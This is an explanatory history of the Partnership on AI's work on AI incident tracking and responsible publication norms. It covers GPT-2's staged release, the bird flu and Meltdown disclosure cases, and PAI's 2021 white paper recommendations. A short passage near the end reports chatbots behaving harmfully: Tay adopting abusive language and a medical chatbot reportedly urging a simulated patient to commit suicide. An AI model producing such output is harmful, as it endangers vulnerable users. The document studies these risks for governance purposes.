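In March 2022 the database's team formed the Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate nonprofit. Its funding had increased fivefold, according to the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022), and it began hiring editors and engineers. Open Philanthropy gave the Collaborative $100,000 as part of its funding for work on risks from advanced AI. In 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety science organization UL Research Institutes, took over development of the software, while the Collaborative remained responsible for the data (UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*).

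McGregor had written on PAI's blog at the launch that he wanted the database to become "community-owned infrastructure", so the move was not a sign that PAI had failed. PAI had given the project its first staff support, access to contributors and a well-known name, but PAI's public attention to it soon faded. PAI's *AI Incident Database* page lists only two posts, the second from January 2021.

PAI seems better at starting such projects than at maintaining them. A database needs editors every week, indefinitely, while PAI mostly works through discussions and published guidance. SafeLife stayed at PAI and its development stopped, while the database left and grew more than twentyfold from its launch size. Two projects are too few to prove this, and the database also had a founder who stayed with it for eight years.

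Independence also removed a possible conflict of interest. Google, one of PAI's funders, was a responsible party in 19 of the 100 incidents CSET classified, though there is no public sign that any funder tried to influence the entries. In January 2026, McGregor described a tight budget and sought sponsors among companies that sell AI compliance services, offering them "direct input into the development of the database". These companies have a commercial interest in how serious AI risks appear, so the separate organization may soon face a similar conflict.

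## Debating whether to publish risky research, 2019–2020

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. AI researchers normally shared their work freely, so the decision started an argument about publication norms, the shared expectations about what to release, when, and to whom if research is open to misuse. PAI joined the argument within weeks and worked on publication norms for the next two years.

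### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

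OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's trained parameters, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model only 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI acknowledged that a well-equipped group could still rebuild GPT-2 from the paper, but expected few organizations to do so at first, leaving time for a public discussion.

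According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI*, posted on fast.ai in 2019, the day after the announcement, made a case for release without claiming to settle the matter. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make, while people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

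In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions of a system first and watches for misuse before publishing stronger ones. It also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
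| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the small difference in scores between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That is a fair argument, but the same scores suggest that the model OpenAI released in August had already brought a larger increase in credibility.

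Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to be usable.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. The delay may have helped, the model may never have been very dangerous, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's findings don't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

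*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists several developers that followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest version of GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, said he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. This restraint was voluntary, and by November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2.

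### The dinner

PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner to discuss whether AI laboratories should review research before publishing it. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* dates the dinner to early March 2019. An OpenAI timeline lists it under February, but also lists GPT-2's February announcement under January, so March is probably right.

The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether it should publish an invented breakthrough, complete with a research paper, code, training data and a trained model. Different groups considered a system that generated video, one that found security flaws in software, or models for conversation and reading comprehension. The security example is especially difficult because a tool that helps a company repair its own software can also help an attacker break into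 someone else's.

Four considerations came up repeatedly:

- How likely and how serious is misuse, what resources would it take, and what benefits would a delay cost? The panel should also ask whether anyone can separate the good uses from the bad ones.
- How much time would withholding the work gain? Other laboratories might publish something similar within months or a few years, and several guests doubted that a company could keep a large project secret for long.
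- Who could prepare defenses if the company warned them in advance, and how much notice would they need?
- Could the researchers have avoided the problem earlier? It is easier to redesign or drop a project at the start than to suppress a finished result.

If a company can only delay a technology, its review panel does little good by blocking publication unless someone uses the delay to prepare.

After the dinner, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred to share risky work within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues did not report the size of each group and called the sample unscientific. Respondents agreed more widely that if the field did restrict publication, laboratories should follow common standards rather than each invent their own.

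*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a larger survey of people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, found wider support for review. 59% agreed that institutions should practice it, although 39% agreed only "somewhat". The question described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and didn't mention a veto, so it was fairly easy to support. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most of these researchers therefore did not think the norm of openness that OpenAI's critics had appealed to always required releasing a trained model like GPT-2.

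Whittlestone (2019) argued in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that such disagreements come from different beliefs and values, which the field needed to understand before it could rethink its norms. A dinner was a sensible way to begin, but OpenAI was an interested party as well as a host. The imaginary cases let guests discuss the principle without judging OpenAI's decision, which probably made the evening calmer but tested that decision less directly.

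At first, the safety group shared the topic with PAI's working group on the Social and Societal Influences of AI, which ran the same exercise at its own meeting. Leibowicz and colleagues expected the results to guide the working group's research. OpenAI and PAI then began a joint project on publication norms in mid-2019, which became a workstream of the Safety-Critical AI program.

### Between publishing everything and nothing

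The workstream treated openness as a matter of degree. Its staff thought that researchers should publish most work as openly as possible, and drew up a menu of options for the exceptions. The Partnership on AI sorted these options by what the researcher restricts:

| Restriction | Options |
|---|---|
| Time | Wait until safeguards are ready (delayed release); publish weaker versions first (staged); wait for a trigger, such as a rival being close to publishing (evented); or announce a fixed date in advance (timed) |
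| Audience | Share with trusted collaborators, relevant experts or selected journalists, or ask people to apply for access |
| Component | Decide separately about the research insight, the data, the model, the code and an interface for using the system |
| License | Limit what recipients may do, for example by forbidding them to pass the material on |

The list of components is the most useful part for an engineer. A team can describe an insight in detail but withhold the trained model, or publish a small dataset that lets others check the results but not train a powerful system. It can release code that runs on one graphics processor, the type of chip commonly used for training, without the code for running it on hundreds. An online interface lets people use a system without a copy of it, and the operator can limit how often they use it.

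Researchers can combine these options, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 when it released the model in stages, gave partners early access, held back the training code, and wrote a legal agreement for sharing models between organizations. The menu did not specify which combination to choose, but PAI supplied questions to help researchers decide. For example, it asked them to imagine an assistant approaching their desk in dread two weeks after publication, and to say what had happened.

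PAI intended these measures to make misuse harder and gain time for a response. It did not expect them to stop misuse permanently. They also had drawbacks: other scientists cannot reproduce a result when they lack essential parts of it, someone has to decide who counts as trusted, and a license won't stop a criminal who is willing to break it.

Restricting who can see dangerous work has since become a practical option. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered-access system, run with a biosecurity organization, for the data and methods behind a study of AI and biological risks. More recently, Aspen Digital argued that individual companies should not decide who gets early access to AI models with strong hacking abilities, and called for standard rules that the public could debate. The researchers at PAI's dinner had also wanted common standards.

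### Credit for a paper that nobody can read

A researcher who delays a paper may lose credit for the discovery if someone else publishes first. PAI suggested solving this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backward from the string to the paper. For example:

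1. In March, a researcher finishes a risky paper and calculates its hash.
2. She publishes the hash somewhere that records the date, and keeps the paper private.
3. In September, another group publishes the same discovery.
4. Once it is safe, she releases her original file. Anyone can calculate its hash, and if the result matches the string from March, the paper already existed then.

At the end, the researcher releases the paper itself. PAI describes this step as "releasing the key", but an ordinary hash has no key.

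The method proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its results are correct. A dishonest researcher could also publish hashes of several contradictory papers and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Until the release, a hiring committee would see only a meaningless string, so the hash would do little to help a researcher find a job.

PAI's other proposal dealt with some of these problems by involving a journal or conference. The authors would tell the reviewers that they might want a delay and ask what the reviewers thought. If the reviewers accepted the paper, the authors could request a later publication date, and withdraw the paper if the organizers refused. They would then add it to a log of accepted but delayed work that they could show to employers. Peer review would make this better evidence of quality than a hash, but more people would see the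 risky paper. PAI presented the procedure as a rough example and said it would need cooperation from the whole field.

### When other laboratories don't wait

In one of PAI's scenarios of failed coordination, an organization builds a system, sees that people could misuse it, and delays the release to work on safeguards. A competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards. The public then faces the danger the first organization wanted to prevent, and that organization has lost its lead and has less reason to wait next time.

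Better risk assessment would not fix this, because the first organization assessed the risk correctly. It needed some assurance that its competitors would also wait, or at least use the same safeguards. In one real case, conversation was enough to change Leahy's mind, but he was one person with no product to sell. A voluntary agreement between companies would be under much more pressure, and PAI could not enforce one.

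In another scenario, a team withholds its training data for safety reasons and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require public data. That problem is much easier to solve because the organizers could add an exception to their rules.

PAI also considered the opposite danger, that a company might describe ordinary commercial secrecy as responsible publication. Crootof called this the pretext problem. She argued that organizations should explain what a system can do and why they are holding it back, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are believable. This works best when outsiders can test some version of the system, as they could with GPT-2, because otherwise they have to trust the company's description.

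### Bird flu

PAI looked for guidance in fields that had faced similar decisions for longer. In 2011, two research groups reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. The Los Angeles Times (2024) traces a long-running controversy to these experiments.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details. Its members feared that the full papers could help terrorists, according to The Scientist. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting instead favored full publication, as The Scientist's *Bird Flu Paper Publication Delayed* reported. The US board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and cleared both, according to Richards in *Bird Flu Papers to Publish*.

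The board's members still disagreed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, supported publishing the *Nature* paper but opposed publishing the other paper, on work done in the Netherlands. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that he did not think anyone knew what to do next time. PAI's staff devoted a post to the case, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020).

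PAI borrowed from biology the idea of matching precautions to risk. US health authorities sort laboratory work into biosafety levels, each with its own containment rules. PAI suggested that the AI field could similarly sort research and recommend a different publication strategy for each level.

The comparison with the flu papers has limits. Those papers were dangerous because they described a few mutations, which an editor could have cut. OpenAI had done almost the reverse, publishing its method and withholding the finished model. The flu researchers also needed specialized laboratories, and their papers went through two journals and a government board, whereas an AI laboratory could put a model online without asking anyone. Biosafety levels would also be hard to copy, because the risk from a general-purpose language model depends so much on how people use it.

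### Meltdown and Spectre

Computer security offered a more practical model, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it and allows time for a fix before telling the public.

Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that could expose private data, made coordinated vulnerability disclosure unusually difficult. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, was among those who found them in June 2017, and the public learned of them on January 3, 2018 (SC Magazine). Dozens of organizations worked on fixes in secret between those dates. TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* reported that they had to announce the flaws earlier than planned after speculation spread and working attack code appeared.

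Deciding whom to tell was a major difficulty. The chipmakers controlled who was told about the flaws, and Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of the Linux operating system, officially heard about them only in late November. A Google engineer later recalled that until the companies met in person, "we were all afraid to talk to one another" (TechTarget). PAI also published a post about this case, *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021).

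Even so, the chipmakers and software companies knew what they had to repair. PAI pointed out that with realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can update. A developer could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking those claims takes work and invites complaints about favoritism. Looking for the right people may also reveal that the dangerous technology exists.

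AI has since put pressure on disclosure in computer security itself. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to give up on secrecy for any flaw found with a language model, reasoning that other people could easily find it too. Coopersmith added that other maintainers facing a flood of reports seemed to agree. Delaying disclosure protects the public only while attackers remain unaware of the flaw, so this is bad news for AI developers who want to rely on the same approach.

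### The consultations of 2020

PAI and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group, held two public consultations on publication norms, on May 13 and 20, 2020. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) then submitted a report with six recommendations, based on its staff's analysis and on what participants had said:

- Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks and outside expert panels, and keep records of papers that reviewers reject as too risky.
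- Allow longer papers, so that researchers can include results that did not support their hypotheses.
- Build a network of peers who assess a model's risks and benefits, partly by imagining themselves in different social positions.
- Require statements of a paper's likely effects on society, as the machine learning conference NeurIPS had just begun to do.
- Have researchers publish the results and social effects they expect before they begin.
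- Add risks to ordinary peer review, with stricter requirements for riskier papers.

The recommendation on expected results resembles what the guests at the 2019 dinner said about acting early. It also draws on psychology, where many researchers publish their plans before an experiment so that they can't quietly change the hypothesis afterward. Longer papers might improve the quality of AI research, but they would do little to prevent misuse.

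The institute also used a broader idea of harm than OpenAI had. One of its examples was a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, which researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw. A police force that used such a system exactly as intended could harass innocent people, so a staged release or a list of trusted users would not solve the problem. Objections like this came from the fairness tradition, and they brought the debate back to the option of not doing the research at all, which neither OpenAI's timetable nor PAI's list of options had included.

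The Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledged that strict norms might hold back innovation or create a "black market" for AI research. It asked publishers to state clearly that the field needed norms, build trust, and coordinate with one another. This was sound advice, but the institute did not say who would write the norms or what would happen to anyone who ignored them.

In December 2020, the discussion reached NeurIPS at a workshop called "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research". Rosie Campbell, who worked on publication norms at PAI, helped organize it.

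## The six recommendations for responsible publication, 2021

PAI's two years of meetings on publication norms led to a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on May 6, 2021, five months after the NeurIPS workshop. Rosie Campbell, who by then headed the Safety-Critical AI program, led the writing. The paper makes two recommendations each to researchers, research team leaders, and conferences and journals. Five of the six encourage people to think and talk about risks, and only the last deals directly with holding research back, the question that had started the debate over GPT-2.

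### Scope and contributors

The white paper is about the downstream consequences of research, meaning its effects on society, usually after someone applies it. These include accidents, deliberate misuse, and effects that appear only years later. Campbell and her contributors separated this subject from research ethics, which includes the treatment of participants and personal data, and from research integrity, which is about honest and reproducible results.

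Many researchers had mixed these up. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible social effects, good and bad. But the US National Science Foundation generally uses "broader impacts" to mean a project's benefits, so some authors described only benefits, while others thought NeurIPS wanted only the risks.

The consequences of research can't be completely separated from the way researchers carry it out, as Srikumar et al. (2022) acknowledged in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*. If researchers collect photographs of faces without consent, that is a problem of research ethics, but the photographs may also make surveillance easier later. Madhulika Srikumar had earlier commented on the white paper as a member of PAI's staff.

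PAI focused on the point of publication, and counted preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publications. It mostly left out funding decisions and products, so a company that builds a powerful system and sells it without publishing anything falls largely outside the recommendations. PAI addressed the recommendations to researchers, research leaders and publishers partly because these groups are closest to peer review and many of them were already PAI partners.

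PAI also decided not to rely on institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies of human subjects in the United States. These boards usually consider only the risks to a study's participants, and the law doesn't require their approval for privately funded work, which includes much AI research. PAI wanted something lighter that people could start using immediately.

Nine outsiders made what PAI called significant contributions. They included Grace Abuhamad of the software company ServiceNow, Ben Zevenbergen of Google, Liesbeth Venema of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and specialists in privacy and design. Another 20 people, from both sides of the divide between safety and ethics research, gave feedback. Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Miles Brundage of OpenAI were on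 the safety side. Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research had worked on fairness. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation also had practical experience with ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, names Gabriel as chair of the 2020 ethics review and Raji as a co-chair of the next one.

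As usual at PAI, the text did not commit any of these people's employers to anything.

### Recommendations for researchers

The first recommendation is to report three things in every paper, even if the conference doesn't ask for them: what the work contributes and why the authors did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it took.

For example, a university team might find a way to clone a person's voice from five seconds of telephone audio, where earlier methods needed several minutes of clean recording. The researchers might hope to restore the voices of patients who can no longer speak and whose only recordings are a few voicemail messages. They would state both the advance and its purpose, so that readers can weigh the benefits against the risks, and would point to possible defenses, such as software that detects cloned speech.

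The researchers would also report that training took two days on a single graphics processor. Other scientists need that figure to repeat the work and estimate its environmental impact. It also indicates that a criminal would need little computing power to build the same thing.

Consequences are harder to discuss well. Every voice-cloning method can help a fraudster impersonate someone, so every paper in the field could carry the same paragraph about fraud. PAI recommends that authors cite an existing discussion of such shared risks and write about the marginal capability, meaning what people can do only with the new method. For the invented team, this is cloning a voice from seconds of recorded speech instead of minutes. That makes it easier to imitate someone who has never posted a recording online, because a voicemail greeting is now enough.

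How much authors write should be proportional to their contribution. A paper that makes cloned voices sound slightly less metallic might need only a sentence and a citation, while the five-second method deserves a fuller discussion. *Should all AI research be published?* (Harris, 2021) summarizes a podcast interview in which Campbell explained this approach. She wanted norms that took as little time as possible, since busy researchers would otherwise ignore them. Most machine learning papers are incremental, so most authors would have little to add.

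The 2020 NeurIPS statements show why a rule like this was attractive. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, including a quarter of those on theory. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, so in that case at least, the length matched the importance of the work.

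*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, a field with obvious potential for misuse. It found that 57% of the papers acknowledged this potential, but only 15% reported countermeasures. The share rises to 70% on the most generous count, which includes general defensive advice and assumes that everyone who kept their code private did so for safety. PAI's advice to mention defenses "where appropriate" would not help much when researchers had no defenses to mention.

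The second recommendation is to make discussing consequences a normal part of research, which it wasn't at most institutions. PAI suggested that researchers hold seminars on the possible effects of their work, ask their advisers and colleagues what worries them, and get to know people in other disciplines. It also recommended design fiction, in which people imagine a future product or situation in enough detail to notice problems. Joseph Lindley, a design researcher at Lancaster University and one of the nine main contributors, may have influenced this suggestion. The university's repository lists Lindley and Campbell as the white paper's authors.

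The voice-cloning team could invite a speech therapist and a bank's fraud investigator to a seminar, because they may know things that are unlikely to come up in a meeting of machine learning researchers. The therapist might know that patients need only a few hundred phrases, so the team could build a much more limited system. The investigator might know that some banks still identify customers by voice.

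### Recommendations for research leaders

In its third recommendation, which would come first in time, PAI asks professors, managers and other leaders to review possible consequences from the moment a team proposes an idea. The review can be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more effort for work that has dangerous applications or greatly advances the field. PAI suggests having some team members think of possible harms and others think of remedies, and asking communities the technology might affect for their views.

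A project is much easier to change before anyone has done the work. If the head of the voice-cloning laboratory asks about fraud at the planning stage, the team can collect data for a detector along with the data for the cloning system. It can also design the software to require a fresh recording in which the speaker gives consent, although this would exclude patients who have only old voicemails. It is better to find that conflict before choosing a method than a week before the conference deadline.

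Later evidence supports PAI on this point. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied papers in which reviewers at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, had flagged an ethical concern. They traced 446 of these papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. They then compared the two versions:

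| Change related to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the flag did not change how the authors did the research. The sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the flags' effect. Even so, by the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and finished most of the experiments.

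Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is a stronger version of early review. It requires AI researchers who apply for funding to identify risks to society and explain how they will reduce them. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues, as PAI did, that reflection works best before researchers settle on their data and models. But Stanford could withhold funding, whereas PAI had put funding outside its scope and could only encourage leaders to discuss risks early.

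The fourth recommendation is that leaders commend researchers who identify negative consequences. PAI recognized that people have good reasons to keep quiet about them. They may lose a grant or a client, a conference may reject their paper on ethical grounds, or a long review may give a rival time to publish first.

Suppose a doctoral student on the voice-cloning team discovers that the cloned voices can fool a bank's identity check. Her professor should thank her publicly and treat the discovery as a contribution, perhaps as the start of a paper on safer identity checks. This is worth doing, but it is the weakest of the six recommendations, because praise doesn't make up for losing a job if the discovery delays the main paper. PAI's earlier ideas about publication credit dealt with that problem more directly.

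### Recommendations for conferences and journals

Publications bring jobs, grants and prestige, so conferences and journals have more power over researchers' behavior than PAI does. The fifth recommendation is that peer reviewers assess how well authors have engaged with the downstream consequences of their work. A publisher could require a separate statement or let authors discuss these consequences anywhere in the paper.

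PAI compared reviewing a paper's discussion of risks to checking whether its authors have read the earlier research on their subject. Reviewers would look at how broad, deep and relevant the discussion is, and could mark down a poor one. They would not decide whether the risks are acceptable. A reviewer of the voice-cloning paper might complain that it discusses fraud in general but never mentions that five seconds of audio is now enough to clone a voice. A clear description of an alarming risk should count in a paper's favor.

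PAI expected reviewers to find this difficult at first. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) had called for sample statements, and PAI echoed that call. It also warned publishers about risks to their reputations, citing the paper on faces and criminality. A university press release had announced that Springer would publish the paper. When researchers protested, Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and that reviewers had rejected it. Ordinary peer review may have worked here, but Springer had no clear public policy to point to when the criticism began.

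The sixth recommendation is a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full. The reviewers should come from several disciplines, because an expert on speech synthesis isn't necessarily an expert on fraud. They would consider papers that are good enough to accept but pose a significant risk, and would first look for a way to publish some version. They could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages, or give the code only to people they have vetted.

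For the voice-cloning paper, the panel might include a security researcher, a speech therapist and someone from an organization that helps fraud victims. They could recommend publishing the general method and the detector, giving the trained model only to hospitals, and withholding the full training code until banks have replaced their voice checks. This would slow criminals, though probably not for long, since the method is cheap to reproduce.

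PAI keeps the fifth and sixth recommendations separate so that authors have less reason to hide serious risks. If the same people reward authors for honesty about risks and reject papers for being risky, an author who admits to a serious danger makes rejection more likely, and authors will learn to mention only harmless problems. With two reviews, the panel can reject a paper that discusses its risks well, and can approve one that discusses them poorly, which the ordinary reviewers will send back for improvement.

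However, this separation protects authors less than it seems to. PAI says that the panel shouldn't judge a paper "solely" on the risks its authors describe, but the panel can still read the description. Someone also has to notice the danger before the paper reaches the panel. If the voice-cloning paper doesn't mention the banks, a reviewer who knows nothing about banking may not flag it, so authors can still benefit from leaving risks out.

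The rule about marginal capability has a similar gap. PAI acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. For example, voice cloning that costs slightly less might become worth using on millions of people. PAI wanted the separate panel to handle such cases, since the harms are already well known and a paper would only repeat them. But under the proportional rule, the paper would address those harms with just a sentence and a citation, which gives an ordinary reviewer little reason to call in the panel.

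### The harms PAI had in mind

The white paper's examples of harm mostly involve surveillance, bias and toxic output. They include software that supposedly inferred sexual orientation or trustworthiness from a face, and facial recognition that helped authorities watch vulnerable groups. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive language from users within a day of its launch in 2016. A medical chatbot reportedly told a simulated patient to commit suicide, and MIT withdrew a set of labeled images because the labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. The examples also include automated misinformation and sexual deepfakes, which are forms of deliberate misuse.

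PAI took lessons from biosecurity and computer security, but it gave no example of an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen or break into a computer, or that escaped its developers' control. This is a little surprising for the product of a safety program. PAI's 2020 job notice for a researcher on the project, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, described publication as a way to reduce "the risks of increasingly advanced systems."

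The choice made sense because these harms had already happened, or at least caused public arguments, and PAI needed to convince researchers who thought consequences were none of their business. They were also the harms researchers tended to think of on their own. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded 300 of the NeurIPS statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24% and privacy in 19%, compared with 6% for effects on the media, such as fake news.

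But the examples don't match the remedies well. As the criminality paper had already shown, staged release and restricted access do little about software that harms people when it works as intended. Tay was a product Microsoft released to the public rather than a paper, so no conference could have reviewed it. The examples support early review within companies better than they support anything PAI asked of publishers.

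### What PAI left for later

PAI listed several unfinished tasks, and said it might take on some of them itself. One was its earlier idea of risk levels modeled on biosafety levels, for which it now offered some criteria. Research might belong in a higher level if it:

- makes an activity possible on a vastly larger scale;
- involves vulnerable communities or legally protected characteristics;
- makes a significant advance in a contentious field;
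- departs radically from common system designs;
- lets a machine impersonate people or their abilities; or
- could infringe human rights or weaken public institutions.

The voice-cloning method clearly meets the fifth condition and arguably several others. Funders, publishers and authors would benefit from knowing this in advance. Levels might also fix the problem with the sixth recommendation, because papers would go to the panel based on their subject rather than their authors' honesty. But PAI did not say how many levels there should be, what would separate them, or which precautions would go with each. It pointed out that journals could write ethical rules for stem cell research because an international society of stem cell scientists had already provided guidance. AI researchers had no such agreement to build on.

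PAI also encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The US created that board after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, and PAI hoped AI researchers would act before a disaster in their own field. PAI acknowledged that a US board can't supervise a global field. It also acknowledged that once the board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers, nobody could tell whether the journals would have followed the original advice.

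A related proposal was a database of experts who could advise authors and reviewers. On its project page, the Partnership on AI had imagined a pool that included security specialists, ethicists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers. They would sign confidentiality agreements, and researchers who followed their advice might receive a stamp of approval. The white paper kept the basic idea but noted that reviewing is normally unpaid, and that people outside universities and large companies may not be able to afford to do it.

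When a company withheld research, it was still hard to tell caution from commercial secrecy. PAI suggested that authors disclose their funding in more detail and report any changes their employer made to a paper, but it didn't know how anyone would enforce this.

The largest gap was product deployment. The line between publishing research and releasing a product is often unclear in AI, and the industry had nothing like aviation's safety standards and risk analysis methods. PAI asked companies to develop common protocols with outside groups, and tried to develop some itself in 2023.

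### PAI's objections to its own advice

The main text of the white paper ends with six pages listing harms the recommendations could cause. PAI was following its own advice, and the list is more candid than most organizations would have published.

Considering the consequences of research takes time away from doing it, and peer reviewers already have too much to do. For authors, the proportional rule addresses this problem well. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the NeurIPS requirement. Most spent less than two hours on their statements, as Nanayakkara and colleagues reported, though they still tended to see the task as a burden.

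The extra work that the separate review requires is a more serious problem. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged 502 papers for ethics review in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions. If three experts read each of those papers, the conference would need about 1,500 extra reviews from people who are hard to find. PAI's database would help the conference find these experts, but they would still need time to do the reviews.

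PAI also worried that clumsy rules would cause resentment. Researchers dislike slow committees, unexplained decisions and forms they can complete without thinking. PAI responded by providing guidance and examples, and it welcomed the checklist that replaced the NeurIPS impact statement in 2021. A checklist makes the task clearer, but it can also make it feel more bureaucratic. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) makes this complaint about the checklists in its field and recommends good sample statements instead.

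Authors and reviewers who think they have covered every risk may also develop a false sense of security and be less careful than if they had never tried. PAI's answer was to keep reflecting as the research develops, but none of the six recommendations includes reviewing a paper again after publication. The voice-cloning method might be fairly harmless when it appears and dangerous two years later, when more banks use voice checks. PAI's incident database could have provided a reason to look again, but the white paper uses it only as a source of examples.

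Some authors may respond to the rules by concealing risks, or by describing their contribution as small so that they have less to discuss. The second problem is limited because reviewers prefer important papers and authors usually exaggerate. But an author can claim a large technical advance and a small practical one. In one of the NeurIPS statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, the authors wrote that their method "does not introduce a radical new capability" and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. That may have been true, but anyone who wanted to avoid the subject would write the same thing, and under PAI's rule it would justify a very short discussion.

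A careful discussion of misuse could also help criminals. PAI suggested that authors submit the sensitive parts to reviewers and leave them out of the published version. This is a reasonable precaution for details such as which banks the cloned voices can fool. How often it matters depends on whether people who want to cause harm lack ideas or resources, a question PAI raised on its project page. Fraudsters hardly need a paper to learn that they could imitate a customer. Leaving out a warning also prevents banks and other researchers from responding to it.

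PAI also worried that researchers might avoid work without an obvious social benefit, although much basic research turns out to be useful later. It repeated that restrictions should be rare. The review at NeurIPS gave little reason for concern in its first years. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2021 organizers described it as "educational, not prohibitive", and Nishi and colleagues count only one rejection on ethical grounds that year. But the number of rejections doesn't show how many projects people never started, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

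The hardest objection is that judgments of risk are subjective. People have different values and accept different levels of danger, and most AI papers are in English, which makes it harder for some authors to explain their views. PAI proposed international human rights law as common ground. That law is more useful for judging a surveillance tool than the voice-cloning method, which violates nobody's rights until someone misuses it.

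PAI also argued that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about which papers are good enough. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS measured this disagreement by having two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of those papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

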